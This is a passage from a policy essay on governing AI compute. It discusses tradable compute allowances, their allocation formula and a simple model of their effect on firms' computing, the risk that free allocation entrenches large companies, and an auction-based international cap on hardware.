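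A law requiring the checks would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. This gives cloud companies that want to act together one reason to prefer a mandate to a voluntary scheme.

### Tradable compute allowances

Another approach is to limit the use of compute and let companies trade the right to use it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a version based on carbon markets. Companies above a set number of FLOP would receive free allowances for the power they use to run AI models. The government would calculate each company's allowances as:

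allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing the company does, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each unit of it. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government can raise or lower it to reward or penalise a company.

Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so both receive 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80, so it sells its spare 20 to the less efficient one, which needs 120. A small but efficient developer could use the income from such sales to compete with larger ones.

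Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computing a company would choose to do. Each operation costs *a*, and *k* describes how quickly extra computing stops improving the results. Without allowances, the company's best choice is:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

If an allowance for one operation sells for *b*, using it means giving up that money, so the choice becomes:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company cuts its computing by 29%, from 10 units to about 7.1. The second formula does not include the number of free allowances, so in this model a larger allocation makes a company richer but does not change how much computing it does.

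That matters for entrenchment because the allocation depends on output, so the largest companies would receive the most. The model also covers only one year, so it leaves out the incentive a company would have to do more computing now if next year's allowances depended on it.

The proposal has more basic limits as an alternative to a compute scheme. It covers running models but not training them, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on development would harm research. It is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, so a provider could comply fully without knowing who its customers were. It is also compulsory for companies above the threshold, so they would have the same reasons to lobby against it as against any other mandate.

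The assistance factor could still be useful as a reward. A government could set it at 1.1 for providers that checked large customers and reported training runs, giving them 10% more allowances than other companies. Members could sell the extra allowances, so the reward would keep its value even after a chip shortage ended. They would also receive it every year, which would give them a reason to stay. But the government would first have to create the allowance market, and no country has one for AI.

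Auctions would avoid giving the largest companies the most free allowances. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap the production of computing hardware and robots. Companies would buy tradable permits to build them, and the public would receive the proceeds. The cap would limit the hardware available for both training and running models. But the richest companies could still outbid everyone else, and the plan requires an international agreement, which would be much harder to reach than a deal with a few cloud companies.
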